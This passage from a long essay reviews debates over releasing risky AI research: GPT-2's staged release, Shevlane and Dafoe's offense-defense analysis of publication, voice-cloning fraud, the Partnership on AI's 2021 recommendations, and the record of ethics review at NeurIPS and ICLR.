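- **Content:** a working system, a version others can modify, source code, training data, trained models, a paper, or ideas for harmful uses.
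- **Timing:** at once, on a fixed date, after regular reviews, after an outside event such as a replication, or in stages.
- **Distribution:** to everyone, to people who ask, to organisations that have passed an audit, or within a trusted group.

The four releases of 2019 combined these options differently.

| Model | Content | Timing | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Paper and progressively larger models | Stages over nine months | Public, with early access for partners |
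| OpenGPT-2 | Full-size weights and a rebuilt dataset | Once the replica was ready | Public |
| Grover | Code and smaller models, then the largest | Two stages | Largest model on request, then public |
| CTRL | All trained models | At once, after a review | Public, with a voluntary code of conduct |

Release options also include how much to publicize the research, because drawing attention to a dangerous use can itself cause harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this an attention hazard and distinguished it from the hazard of publishing data or a finished tool. Precautions against one hazard can make another worse. OpenAI withheld the weights but announced the danger prominently and demonstrated the full model to journalists, which may have alerted people who had never thought of using a language model for propaganda. The publicity also encouraged others to work on detection.

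Ovadya and Whittlestone warned of several ways restrictions could fail. Two harmless pieces of research may become dangerous in combination, and progress may come in steps so small that nobody can say which one made the research too risky to release. Developers who ignore an agreement can also gain an advantage over those who keep it. To make careful release less of a burden, Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted outside experts to assess research, and they wanted institutions to vet people who requested access. They also encouraged researchers to evaluate the impact of their papers, a year before the AI conference NeurIPS began asking for impact statements.

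In a second paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) examined why people disagreed. They pointed out that the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for AI, said both that AI research should remain open to all and that prudence could require restricting access when misuse was likely and endangered public health or safety. They suggested that most disputes stemmed from different beliefs about how large the risks were, whether restrictions worked, and whether more dangerous systems would arrive soon enough to justify practising now.

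MIT Technology Review collected reactions in August that fit this analysis. Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the release as practice for releasing more powerful systems. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had achieved little for such an easily copied model but might set a useful precedent. These views are compatible, because Cohen was judging the GPT-2 release itself, while Clark was considering its effect on later decisions.

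Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that agreed procedures could guard against concentrated power and against companies citing misuse to hide commercial motives, two dangers the 2018 report had raised. The basic disagreement continues, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists mandatory or conditional openness among the main tensions its participants raised.

### What the delay achieved

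Over the nine months, OpenAI and its partners learned useful things about how convincing the text was, how poorly detectors worked and how easily extremists could adapt the model. Most of this came from giving partners the full model privately, which OpenAI could have done without a staged public release. The public stages mainly let OpenAI watch for misuse, and it found almost none.

It is less clear whether the measurements guided the decision. In August OpenAI said that the evidence on credibility made it more cautious. In November it still considered detection inadequate but published the full model, citing the small gain in credibility over the previous version and the lack of observed misuse. Its updates listed factors to weigh but named no credibility score or detection rate that would have stopped the next release, so outsiders could not tell which findings would have changed the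 plan.

OpenAI probably overestimated the danger of GPT-2 itself. The model was unreliable, and using it for propaganda took a lot of human effort. But when OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse in November, full-size models had been public for only about ten weeks. Ovadya and Whittlestone had warned against reading too much into a lack of visible misuse. Before a new capability causes lasting harm, people with bad intentions have to learn about it, make it usable and find it worthwhile. Their example was Face2Face, software for changing a person's expressions in a video, which after three years had still not become an easy-to-use product.

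The broader fear that easily made synthetic media would be misused already had some support in 2019. Criminals were using imitation voices for fraud, and harassers were using face-swapping software against journalists, though these cases did not involve GPT-2. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable.

Clark later became warier of acting on such forecasts. In remarks quoted by Willison (2024), he cautioned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, partly because forecasters can misjudge how severe the effects will be. He still supported the original GPT-2 recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically.

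Nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. The groups that replicated GPT-2 but kept their versions private may have been following OpenAI's example, or may have had their own reasons. The case is also weak evidence about models that are expensive to copy. By 2024, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could retrain the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20, as Willison noted, and even the full-size replica had cost only about $50,000. Two students could not copy one of today's leading models, although a rival company might.

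## Shevlane and Dafoe's test of whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Both sides of the argument over GPT-2 used comparisons with computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan, who had helped replicate the model, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, at first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When Salesforce published CTRL, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued, by comparison with security research, that this was a reason for more openness.

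Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing research that someone could misuse does more to cause the misuse or to prevent it. They borrowed a term from international relations, where the offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Applied to knowledge, the balance is whether publishing a piece of it helps attackers or defenders more. An attacker here is anyone who would use the research to do deliberate harm, and a defender is anyone who would try to prevent that harm. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons from software carried over to AI.

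### What publication gives an attacker

Publication gives attackers nothing new if they would have had the knowledge anyway, a condition Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers. A national intelligence agency may employ researchers who can repeat a laboratory's work, while a gang of fraudsters probably does not.

Attackers must also be able to understand and apply what they read. Some never read research papers or could not follow them. Others understand a paper but lack the money or further know-how to use it. At the other extreme, a publication may contain everything an attack requires. Even knowledge meant for defence can help attackers, since someone who knows how a detector works can find ways to evade it.

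These two conditions conflict, because the people most able to use a discovery are also the most likely to make it themselves. Publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone.

The width of the zone depends on how hard the knowledge is to discover and to use. A discovery that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made extends the zone upwards to include almost every capable attacker. Publishing a ready-made program for exploiting a software flaw extends the zone downwards to people with hardly any skill.

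An AI release often contains several kinds of knowledge, and each helps different people. An important new idea mostly helps strong research teams that were close to finding it themselves. Code adds little for those teams, which could write their own from the paper, but it helps less skilled people. Weights help anyone who could not afford to train the model, so they matter more as training becomes more expensive.

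By choosing what to withhold, a developer therefore also chooses whom to hinder. When OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and withheld the full weights, it did little to stop a well-funded government team, but it could delay a spammer. A developer that published weights and kept its training method secret would help the spammer at once, while rival laboratories would still have to work out how to build the next model. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against looking only at the most capable attackers. Many people who wanted a text generator could not build one without help, even if a hostile state might have.

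### What publication gives a defender

Defenders, too, gain only if they did not already have the knowledge and can use it. A warning about a weakness is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew about that one, but redundant when a technology has only one obvious misuse and everyone has already thought of it.

Shevlane and Dafoe add three questions that apply only to defenders. The first is how many more people or organisations will work on a solution once they know of the problem. Publishing an attack does not guarantee that anyone will. In the neighbouring field of attacks on AI systems, *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) finds more research on attacks than on defences in several subfields, including speech recognition and language models.

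Another factor is whether an effective solution exists. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the system works. Sometimes defenders only need to detect an attack, but some attacks are too powerful to stop even with advance warning.

A solution must also reach the people who need it, which may be easy or very difficult. A website's owner can fix its code once and protect every visitor. But if millions of people must each replace a lock or change a habit, many will remain unprotected for years.

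Researchers can shift the balance toward defenders by publishing more of what helps them. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malicious software that adapts to the programs meant to catch it, comes with the complete code of its detector but describes the attacking software only in outline. Many researchers do not hold back in this way. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), an audit of AI agents that researchers had built for hacking, found public source code for at least 21 prototypes, or 39% of those it covered.

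### Why software is a special case

Publishing software flaws often makes people safer. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it over the internet. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Keeping a flaw secret therefore protects users less than secrecy would in other fields. Shevlane and Dafoe compared software with fields where defenders have a harder task.

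| Published knowledge | Available defence | Likely balance |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch, usually quick to write and spread | Often favours defenders, once the maker has had time to prepare |
| How to make a dangerous virus | A vaccine or treatment for some viruses and none for others | Worse for defenders where no treatment exists |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | New locks without a master key, fitted by hand | Favours attackers while the old locks remain |
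| How to enrich uranium | Almost none | Strongly favours attackers |

A researcher with a background in computer security published the master-key method in 2003, and locksmiths called this irresponsible. Each side was following the custom of its own field, but the locksmiths better understood what a repair would involve. Owners of offices, hotels and apartment buildings would have had to give up a useful system and change their locks one by one.

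Uranium enrichment is the extreme case. If scientists had published the engineering details in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become more able to destroy each other's cities. Publication would hardly have helped them protect their own, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe noted, however, that a country with nuclear weapons may deter others from attacking it.

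Disclosing software flaws may now be helping defenders less than it used to. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) describe three conditions under which responsible disclosure protects users. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the software's maker must be able to patch it before they find it, and users must install the patch before attackers can use it to work out the flaw. AI weakens all three conditions, because attackers can use AI agents to find the same flaw cheaply and can now turn a patch into a working attack in hours instead of days or weeks.

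Landolt and colleagues used a game between one attacker and one defender to study what happens when both use the same AI model. If both receive it at once, the attacker still has the shorter task, since the defender must test a patch and wait for people to install it. In the game, the defender does best when it receives the AI model before the public does. This result depends on the game's simplifying assumptions, but it supports Shevlane and Dafoe's view that a developer should compare several ways of disclosing, including who learns what and when.

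### The cloned voice of a chief executive

In March 2019 criminals used AI to imitate the voice of a German company's chief executive, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). They phoned the head of the company's British energy subsidiary and told him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour.

Shevlane and Dafoe used this kind of fraud to show how hard it can be to fix a social weakness or detect a fake, but the example can illustrate their whole test. Suppose a laboratory has found a way to clone a voice from a much shorter recording and is deciding whether to publish the method, code and weights.

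Fraudsters are unlikely to invent the method themselves, but they may not need to, because they can already buy something similar. The Next Web's *Fraudsters deepfake CEO’s voice to trick manager into transferring $243,000* (2019) reported that the 2019 criminals used commercially available software. However, the new method would let fraudsters imitate people who have barely spoken in public, which existing products do not.

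Few fraudsters could turn a research paper into a working program. Many more could run published code with finished weights, and others could wait for a company to build the method into an app. Besides a cloned voice, fraudsters need to know who can authorise a payment, invent a plausible reason for it and have a bank account ready. Professional fraudsters already know how to do these things, so they are in the "Goldilocks zone" for the weights, where they can use them but most couldn't produce them. If the laboratory also publishes a detector, they can use it to select fakes that it doesn't catch.

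The warning has little value to defenders, because banks and security companies have known since 2019 that criminals could clone voices. They have the expertise to use the laboratory's model, for example to train a detector, though a company's accounts clerk does not. Banks, insurers and telephone companies also have money to spend on a solution, but most of those inclined to look for one already had a reason to start before this publication.

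Detecting fake voices is a poor solution even if it works in the laboratory. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that someone would have to monitor telephone calls and pay for a lot of computing, and that the system would sometimes flag genuine callers. The underlying weakness is that people recognise one another by voice, and this is too useful for them to give up.

A company can still protect its money by refusing to accept a voice as authorisation. Staff could ring back on a number they already have, or a second person could approve each large payment. But every company has to adopt such checks separately, and employees have to follow them even when someone who sounds like their boss says there is no time. Publication would therefore probably help attackers more than defenders, especially if it included the weights.

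Events since 2020 support the claim that this weakness is hard to repair. On 5 November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly targeted thousands of companies and took about $129 million (Brinsa 2026, *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*). The prosecutors say the group imitated chief executives and then lawyers. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott 2026) describes both voice and video fakes. No court has convicted any of the men on these charges.

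In one email from the indictment, the supposed chief executive told a bank employee about a confidential deal, attached a non-disclosure agreement and named an outside lawyer to call. The demand for secrecy gave the employee a reason not to check with anyone. Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, attributes the losses more to payment procedures that let a convincing voice authorise a transfer than to the quality of the fakes. If so, some companies that needed a fairly simple precaution still lacked it after seven years of warnings. But it is unclear from the case how much the fraudsters relied on published research and how much on products they could have bought anyway.

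### The conclusion about AI research

Shevlane and Dafoe expected many misuses of AI to resemble the cloned voice. AI automates things that people do, such as talking, writing and playing poker, so its misuse often interferes with how people deal with one another, which is usually harder to change than code. The advice to warn the public about machine-written text has the same problem, because readers who become suspicious of everything will also stop believing true reports.

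They were also sceptical about detection, which Zellers had offered as the main defence against fake news. When the Grover team filtered out the articles its detector could recognise, the rest were harder to catch, unless the detector had many of them to learn from. An attacker with a free copy of the detector could do the same filtering.

Defenders may also need publication less than attackers do. In 2020 Facebook employed many AI researchers and spent heavily to protect its platform, so it was more likely than most attackers to discover a relevant method without publication. This argument is weaker when the defenders are small companies or members of the public.

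Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes people less secure in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing software flaws. They did not estimate the fraction. They based their conclusion on general features of AI and a few examples, and called for more work on how to measure and weigh the factors that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders.

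Shevlane and Dafoe also left out every benefit of publication other than security, such as economic growth, scientific progress and the chance for outsiders to see what laboratories are doing. A better voice-cloning method might help people who have lost the ability to speak, and that benefit could outweigh the additional fraud. They therefore wanted their test to be one consideration among several in setting publication norms. The test covers only deliberate misuse, not wider effects such as unemployment or military instability, though they suggested that a similar analysis could apply to careless users.

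In the discussion under *[Link and commentary] The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, one early reader worried that people would tick boxes on such a list of factors instead of thinking about a new threat. Another replied that even ticking boxes would be an improvement where researchers otherwise gave the risks almost no thought.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers deciding whether to publish risky work to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They wanted researchers to disregard two common arguments for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing and that the work adds only a little to what is already public.

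Their test therefore differs from a simple forecast of what one publication will cause. Under the test, publishing a method does less harm if attackers would have discovered it themselves, but not if another laboratory would have published it. Shevlane and Dafoe did not explain this difference at length, but it makes sense because publication norms can influence other laboratories but not criminals. If ten laboratories each publish because they expect the other nine to do so, their prediction comes true only because all ten acted on it.

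The strongest objection is that a lone developer cannot decide what the whole field releases, so it may lose a great deal by holding back and still prevent nothing. A researcher who withholds a result can lose the credit for it, a company can lose customers, and the public loses the benefits of the work until someone else publishes.

This objection is stronger when more others could publish the result. Suppose each of them independently has a 90% chance of withholding it. If there are nine others, a laboratory that holds back has a 39% chance of keeping the result out of public view (0.9⁹). If there are 49, the chance falls to 0.6%. Restraint is worth considering with nine others but close to futile with 49, even though almost everyone is being careful.

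AI research in 2019 was closer to the second case. Shevlane notes in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a later doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, that one AI conference in 2020 accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. More than half came from universities, which have little power to stop their staff publishing. Progress also came in small steps, so most of what anyone needed to copy a model was already public. Shevlane still considered the staged release of GPT-2 a partial success because of the delay it achieved.

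Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, was one of the people who held back. In June 2019 he announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and intended to publish it. Jack Clark of OpenAI called him and explained in more detail how people might misuse the model. Leahy accepted this but still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, and that what mattered was whether AI researchers would get used to letting one another take time over a release before they had built anything really dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept the model private.

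The field-wide argument therefore persuaded Leahy, whom a warning about the particular model had not convinced. His case also illustrates the objection. His replica was much weaker than he had thought, and the Brown students soon published a better one, so his restraint must have had little effect on the supply of text generators. Its value lay in the precedent, but Leahy later told Shevlane that he considered such coordination "hopelessly intractable".

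Restraint can even delay the wrong people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns counterfactual possession into a calculation. If a group finds a substitute for a withheld model at an average rate of *λ* per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is

e^(−λt)

This is also how much an immediate release raises the group's chance of having the capability at that date. In the starting example, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70.

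| Group | Increase after one year | Increase after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 39 percentage points | 15 |
| Ordinary defenders | 50 | 25 |
| Casual attackers with no other source | About 100 | About 100 |

Defenders gain more from the release than sophisticated attackers, who would probably have stolen, copied or bought something similar. But casual attackers gain the most, so comparing these gains alone does not favour release. Commey found that the best policy also depends on how much harm each group does and how much protection defenders can produce.

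Commey's rates include models released by competitors, which Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to leave out. Suppose half of the sophisticated attackers' rate comes from such releases. If every developer held back, these attackers' chance of having a substitute within a year would fall from 61% to 38%. Defenders would lose the same source. The 61% figure is the relevant one for a single developer deciding what to do tomorrow, but someone deciding which norm to support needs the 38% figure.

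Dafoe has since stressed that competition limits such choices. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he argued that a group can decline a technology only until a rival gains enough from it to pressure the group into adopting it. His example was Japan, which gave up firearms for about 200 years, until American steamships arrived with cannon in 1853. Dafoe was talking about adopting technologies, not publishing research, but a developer that withholds a model while its competitors release theirs is in a similar position.

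The rule is therefore more convincing for choosing norms than for instructing a developer acting alone. A developer that wants the whole field to withhold something has good reason to say so publicly, approach the few others that could publish it and hold back while they decide. Once an equivalent is freely available, further restraint protects very little. The rule is most convincing when only a few organisations can produce the result, as with the most expensive models today, because each then has a real chance of making restraint work.

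Coordination across the field is harder to use as an answer to the claim that a paper adds only a small step to earlier work, because it cannot withdraw what is already public. But risk can build up through many small steps, as Ovadya and Whittlestone had warned, so Shevlane and Dafoe recommended judging a paper by the family of methods likely to develop from it. GPT-2, for example, was hard to steer towards propaganda, but Grover and CTRL soon made such steering easier.

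In the thesis, Shevlane found that the precautions researchers had tried by then all neglected this gradual build-up, because they dealt with one model or paper at a time. Shevlane suggested that delaying all of a laboratory's papers by a year might seem arbitrary but could match the way the risk grows better than carefully reviewing each one.

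## The Partnership on AI's six recommendations of 2021

Leahy, a student, had decided that AI researchers would never coordinate on what to publish. The Partnership on AI, with members from across the field, was better placed to try. It spent two years holding meetings on how to publish AI research responsibly, and looked at how biologists and computer security researchers handle dangerous findings. In May 2020 it held two public consultations with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit, and later that year hosted a workshop at the NeurIPS conference. The institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed impact statements, extra pages for authors and changes to peer review.

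Some researchers at these meetings thought the effects of their work on society were not their concern, while others felt responsible but didn't know what to do. The Partnership believed that AI was advancing too fast for it to wait for a consensus. On 6 May 2021 it published a white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, as a first step and asked for feedback. Rosie Campbell led the work, Ovadya contributed to it, and Shevlane and Brundage commented. The white paper did not represent the views of any particular member of the Partnership.

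### Six recommendations for three groups

The white paper deals with "downstream consequences", meaning the effects of research on society, usually after someone applies it. These include accidents and unsuitable uses as well as deliberate misuse, so the white paper's subject is wider than Shevlane and Dafoe's.

| Group | Recommendation | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Report more in papers | The size of the contribution, the reason for the work, its likely consequences and the computing used |
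| Researchers | Make it normal to discuss consequences | Seminars, questions to colleagues, work with other disciplines |
| Research leaders | Review consequences earlier | Discussion from the first idea onwards, with changes of plan where needed |
| Research leaders | Commend people who identify harms | Support for staff who draw attention to risks |
| Conferences and journals | Add consequences to peer review | Reviewers judge how well authors have considered them |
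| Conferences and journals | Review risk separately | A panel from several disciplines considers whether and how to publish |

The Partnership wanted authors to report how much computing power they used, partly because this indicates what an attacker would need to train a similar model. It wanted earlier reviews because researchers can still change a project at the start, whereas by publication they may have to withdraw it. MIT, for example, had taken down an image dataset and apologised because the labels contained slurs. Stanford researchers had designed a stronger version of early review in 2020. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) describes their process, which required applicants to consider a project's effects on society before they could receive funding.

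A researcher who notices a danger may have good reasons to keep quiet. Funders may lose interest, a conference may reject the paper, or a rival may publish first while reviewers deliberate. The Partnership therefore asked research leaders to praise people who speak up. It thought researchers should publish most work as widely as possible, and did not want secrecy to become normal.

### Why conferences need two reviews

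Under the Partnership's plan, ordinary reviewers would judge how thoroughly authors had discussed the consequences of their work, much as they judge whether authors know the earlier literature. A separate panel, not the ordinary reviewers, would decide whether papers flagged as risky were too dangerous to publish. The panel would also look for safer ways to publish, such as removing some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

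One reason for the separation is that a reviewer who can find a mistake in an algorithm may know little about fraud or surveillance. The other is that authors would hide the worst risks if admitting them could get a paper rejected.

Suppose two teams submit similar voice-cloning methods. One explains in detail how criminals could use its method, while the other mentions only the electricity it used. A single review that relied on the teams' accounts might reject the first paper and accept the second. With two reviews, the panel can credit the first team for its candour and examine both methods for the same danger. The Partnership therefore warned panels not to rely solely on what authors write.

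Separate reviews weaken the incentive to hide risks but can't remove it. A frank discussion of risks may still bring a paper to the panel's attention, especially if ordinary reviewers decide which papers to flag.

### How much an author should write

The Partnership recommended that authors concentrate on the "marginal capability increase" of their work, which is what people can do with it that they could not do before. If every paper on face recognition had to discuss surveillance in general, most would repeat the same paragraph. Authors could cite earlier papers for the general risks, and should write more when their own contribution is larger.

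The Partnership gave video manipulation as an example of research with clear risks, because people can use it to make sexual deepfakes of others without their consent. If a paper uses a known method to make face-swapping slightly more realistic, it could cite a full discussion of deepfakes and add a sentence or two about what the extra realism changes.

Suppose another paper reduces the material needed from an hour of video to a single photograph, and makes the swap work live on an ordinary laptop. Its authors should explain that almost anyone with a photograph online could now be a victim, and that criminals could impersonate people during video calls. They should also describe legitimate uses, such as film effects, and any method of detecting the fakes. A risk panel might ask them to hold back the code while other researchers improve detection.

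A small improvement can still have a large effect. Suppose each attempt at a video fraud costs a criminal $100 and brings in $1,000 if it succeeds. If 9% of attempts succeed, the average return is $90 and the fraud loses money. If the first, incremental paper raises the success rate to 11%, the average return is $110 and the criminal has a reason to repeat the fraud thousands of times.

The Partnership acknowledged in a footnote that an incremental advance could push a harmful technology past such a tipping point. It still saw little use in making authors repeat well-known harms, and left these cases to the separate risk review, which could recommend delaying or withholding the paper. Its rule therefore covered how much authors should write, whereas researchers later used marginal risk to judge whether developers should release model weights at all.

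Authors can easily turn the first idea into the second. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) read 231 discussions of societal impact from NeurIPS 2021. Some authors argued that their paper had the same risks as the rest of its subfield and added no new ones, implying that they did not need to address those risks. Some ethics reviewers reasoned similarly. One wrote that people could misuse a type of image generator, but that this was not unique to the paper and should not prevent its acceptance.

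Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to disregard this argument because many small steps can add up. The Partnership's risk panels could consider the combined effect, but only if someone sends them a paper that looks unremarkable on its own.

### Problems the Partnership anticipated

The Partnership devoted six pages to what might go wrong with its recommendations. Researchers and reviewers were already short of time. If the new procedures were slow or superficial, researchers might resent them and treat them as box-ticking. Authors might also understate their contribution, since a smaller contribution called for less discussion of risk. Companies might write about minor risks to distract from those of their main business.

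Even a sincere review could create a false sense of security, because nobody can foresee every consequence. A good list of possible misuses might also give criminals ideas. The Partnership suggested that authors could submit such a list for review and remove parts of it before publication.

The Partnership also admitted that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding research for safety or to protect its technology. Its project page had described how a company could adopt an overly restrictive release policy and call it responsible publication. The 2018 report on malicious use had warned of the same thing, but neither the Partnership nor the report proposed a reliable way to detect it.

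The white paper was also limited by its focus on publication, since AI companies often move straight from research to products. The Partnership wrote that there was often "no clear line" between the two. A company can keep a method secret and still sell millions of people a model that uses it. Shevlane similarly criticized publication norms for treating AI only as information.

The Partnership addressed products in October 2023 with draft guidance on deploying foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Its advice varied with the model's capability and the type of release. For the most capable models, the Partnership favoured starting with restricted access or a staged release before considering open weights.

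### From impact statements to a checklist

In 2020, before the white paper appeared, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both positive and negative. Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that their authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

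In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 90% of papers attempted one, and even 75% of theory papers did. The average statement was 169 words long. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had by far the longest, at 4,337 words, including a detailed discussion of misuse.

Authors tended to discuss benefits more than harms, and some mentioned no harms. They also had little guidance and little reason to make an effort. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on their statement, and nearly half spent less than one.

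NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in March 2021, six weeks before the white paper came out. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance but also more freedom over how to discuss these matters. The checklist included a question about whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society, alongside questions about limitations, data and reproducibility. Authors could answer "no" without risking rejection for that alone. Any discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight pages to nine.

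Far fewer authors discussed societal impact once they had a choice. Liu and colleagues found such discussions in 32.9% of the papers from 2021. They searched for phrases such as "societal impact", while Ashurst and colleagues examined a compulsory section, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. But the difference in method probably can't explain such a large gap. Of the 231 discussions Liu and colleagues read closely, 11% proposed a way of reducing harm and about 2% described one the authors had already put into practice.

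The checklist had a clearer effect on whether researchers disclosed workers' pay. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examined papers that used crowdsourcing, in which many people do small tasks online, to collect data. Many more authors reported what they had paid these workers after the checklist asked about it. The checklist also asked whether an ethics board had reviewed the research, but reporting of that did not rise significantly.

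The Partnership had some influence on the ethics guidelines that NeurIPS adopted in 2021. In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) wrote that they were responding to requests for more structure and transparency from the Partnership and others.

### Ethics review in practice

NeurIPS also had a separate ethics review much like the one the Partnership recommended. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions that year. The organisers accepted eight papers on condition that the authors dealt with ethical problems, and all eight met the conditions. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

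The process depended on reviewers flagging the right papers, but they did so inconsistently. As an experiment, NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, they disagreed in about a quarter of cases on whether it raised an ethical issue. Late in the process, the organisers searched for keywords and found unflagged papers on generating faces and voices.

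NeurIPS reviewers flagged 474 papers for ethical concerns in 2022 and 502 in 2023, but flagged papers fell from 4.37% to 3.77% of submissions (NeurIPS, 2023). Few of these cases were severe. In 2022 the conference confirmed ethical issues in 31 submissions, and its ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four (NeurIPS, 2022).

The current rules are similar. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete the checklist but not to write a separate section on impacts. Ethics reviewers advise, but only the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, which they do in extreme cases. NeurIPS also asks authors who release models with a high risk of misuse to include safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept, much like the one Salesforce published with CTRL.

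An author can still complete the checklist without discussing any harm. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) answered "no" to the question about impacts and explained that it had mentioned only positive ones, which may be reasonable for a paper on statistical testing. But *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that the long NeurIPS checklist teaches researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy, which is close to the box-ticking that the Partnership feared.

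Some conferences have tried to make the answers matter more. In 2025, EMNLP, a conference on language processing, decided to publish authors' checklists with their accepted papers. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) explains that the organisers hoped authors would think more carefully if colleagues could read their answers.

The best evidence on whether ethics review changes research comes from ICLR, another major AI conference, where reviewers flagged 107 submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn but later reappeared in public. They compared the submitted and public versions to see what the authors had done about the original concern.

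| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The changes to methods and procedures included removing personal identifiers, obtaining consent and restricting access to data. Even in these cases, comparing versions cannot establish that the flag caused the change. But Nishi and colleagues could not count researchers who abandoned a project because of a flag, so they may have missed some of the strongest effects. The flags covered fairness, privacy and other concerns as well as misuse.

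Nishi and colleagues read 25 review histories in full and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. They recommended that conferences make authors disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit. They also wanted ethics review to begin before researchers collected data and ran experiments. The Partnership had given research leaders similar advice in 2021, but a conference usually sees a paper only when the work is finished.

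### What laboratories keep back

Conference rules affect only submitted papers, and a company can stop a paper long before it is submitted. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

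The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one DeepMind researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017, and competitors built products on it.

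DeepMind reportedly imposed the embargo for competitive reasons. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a shift from open research towards commercial products. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind also blocked some papers entirely, including those that contained sensitive details of its Gemini models or compared Gemini unfavourably with rivals. DeepMind responded, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, that under the rules, researchers knew early what they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

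Both accounts could be true, because a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and withhold the few that would most help a competitor. The reports are about one company and rely largely on what its staff told a newspaper. They fit the prediction in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that competition will make developers more secretive, but they do not show that leading laboratories as a group now publish less.

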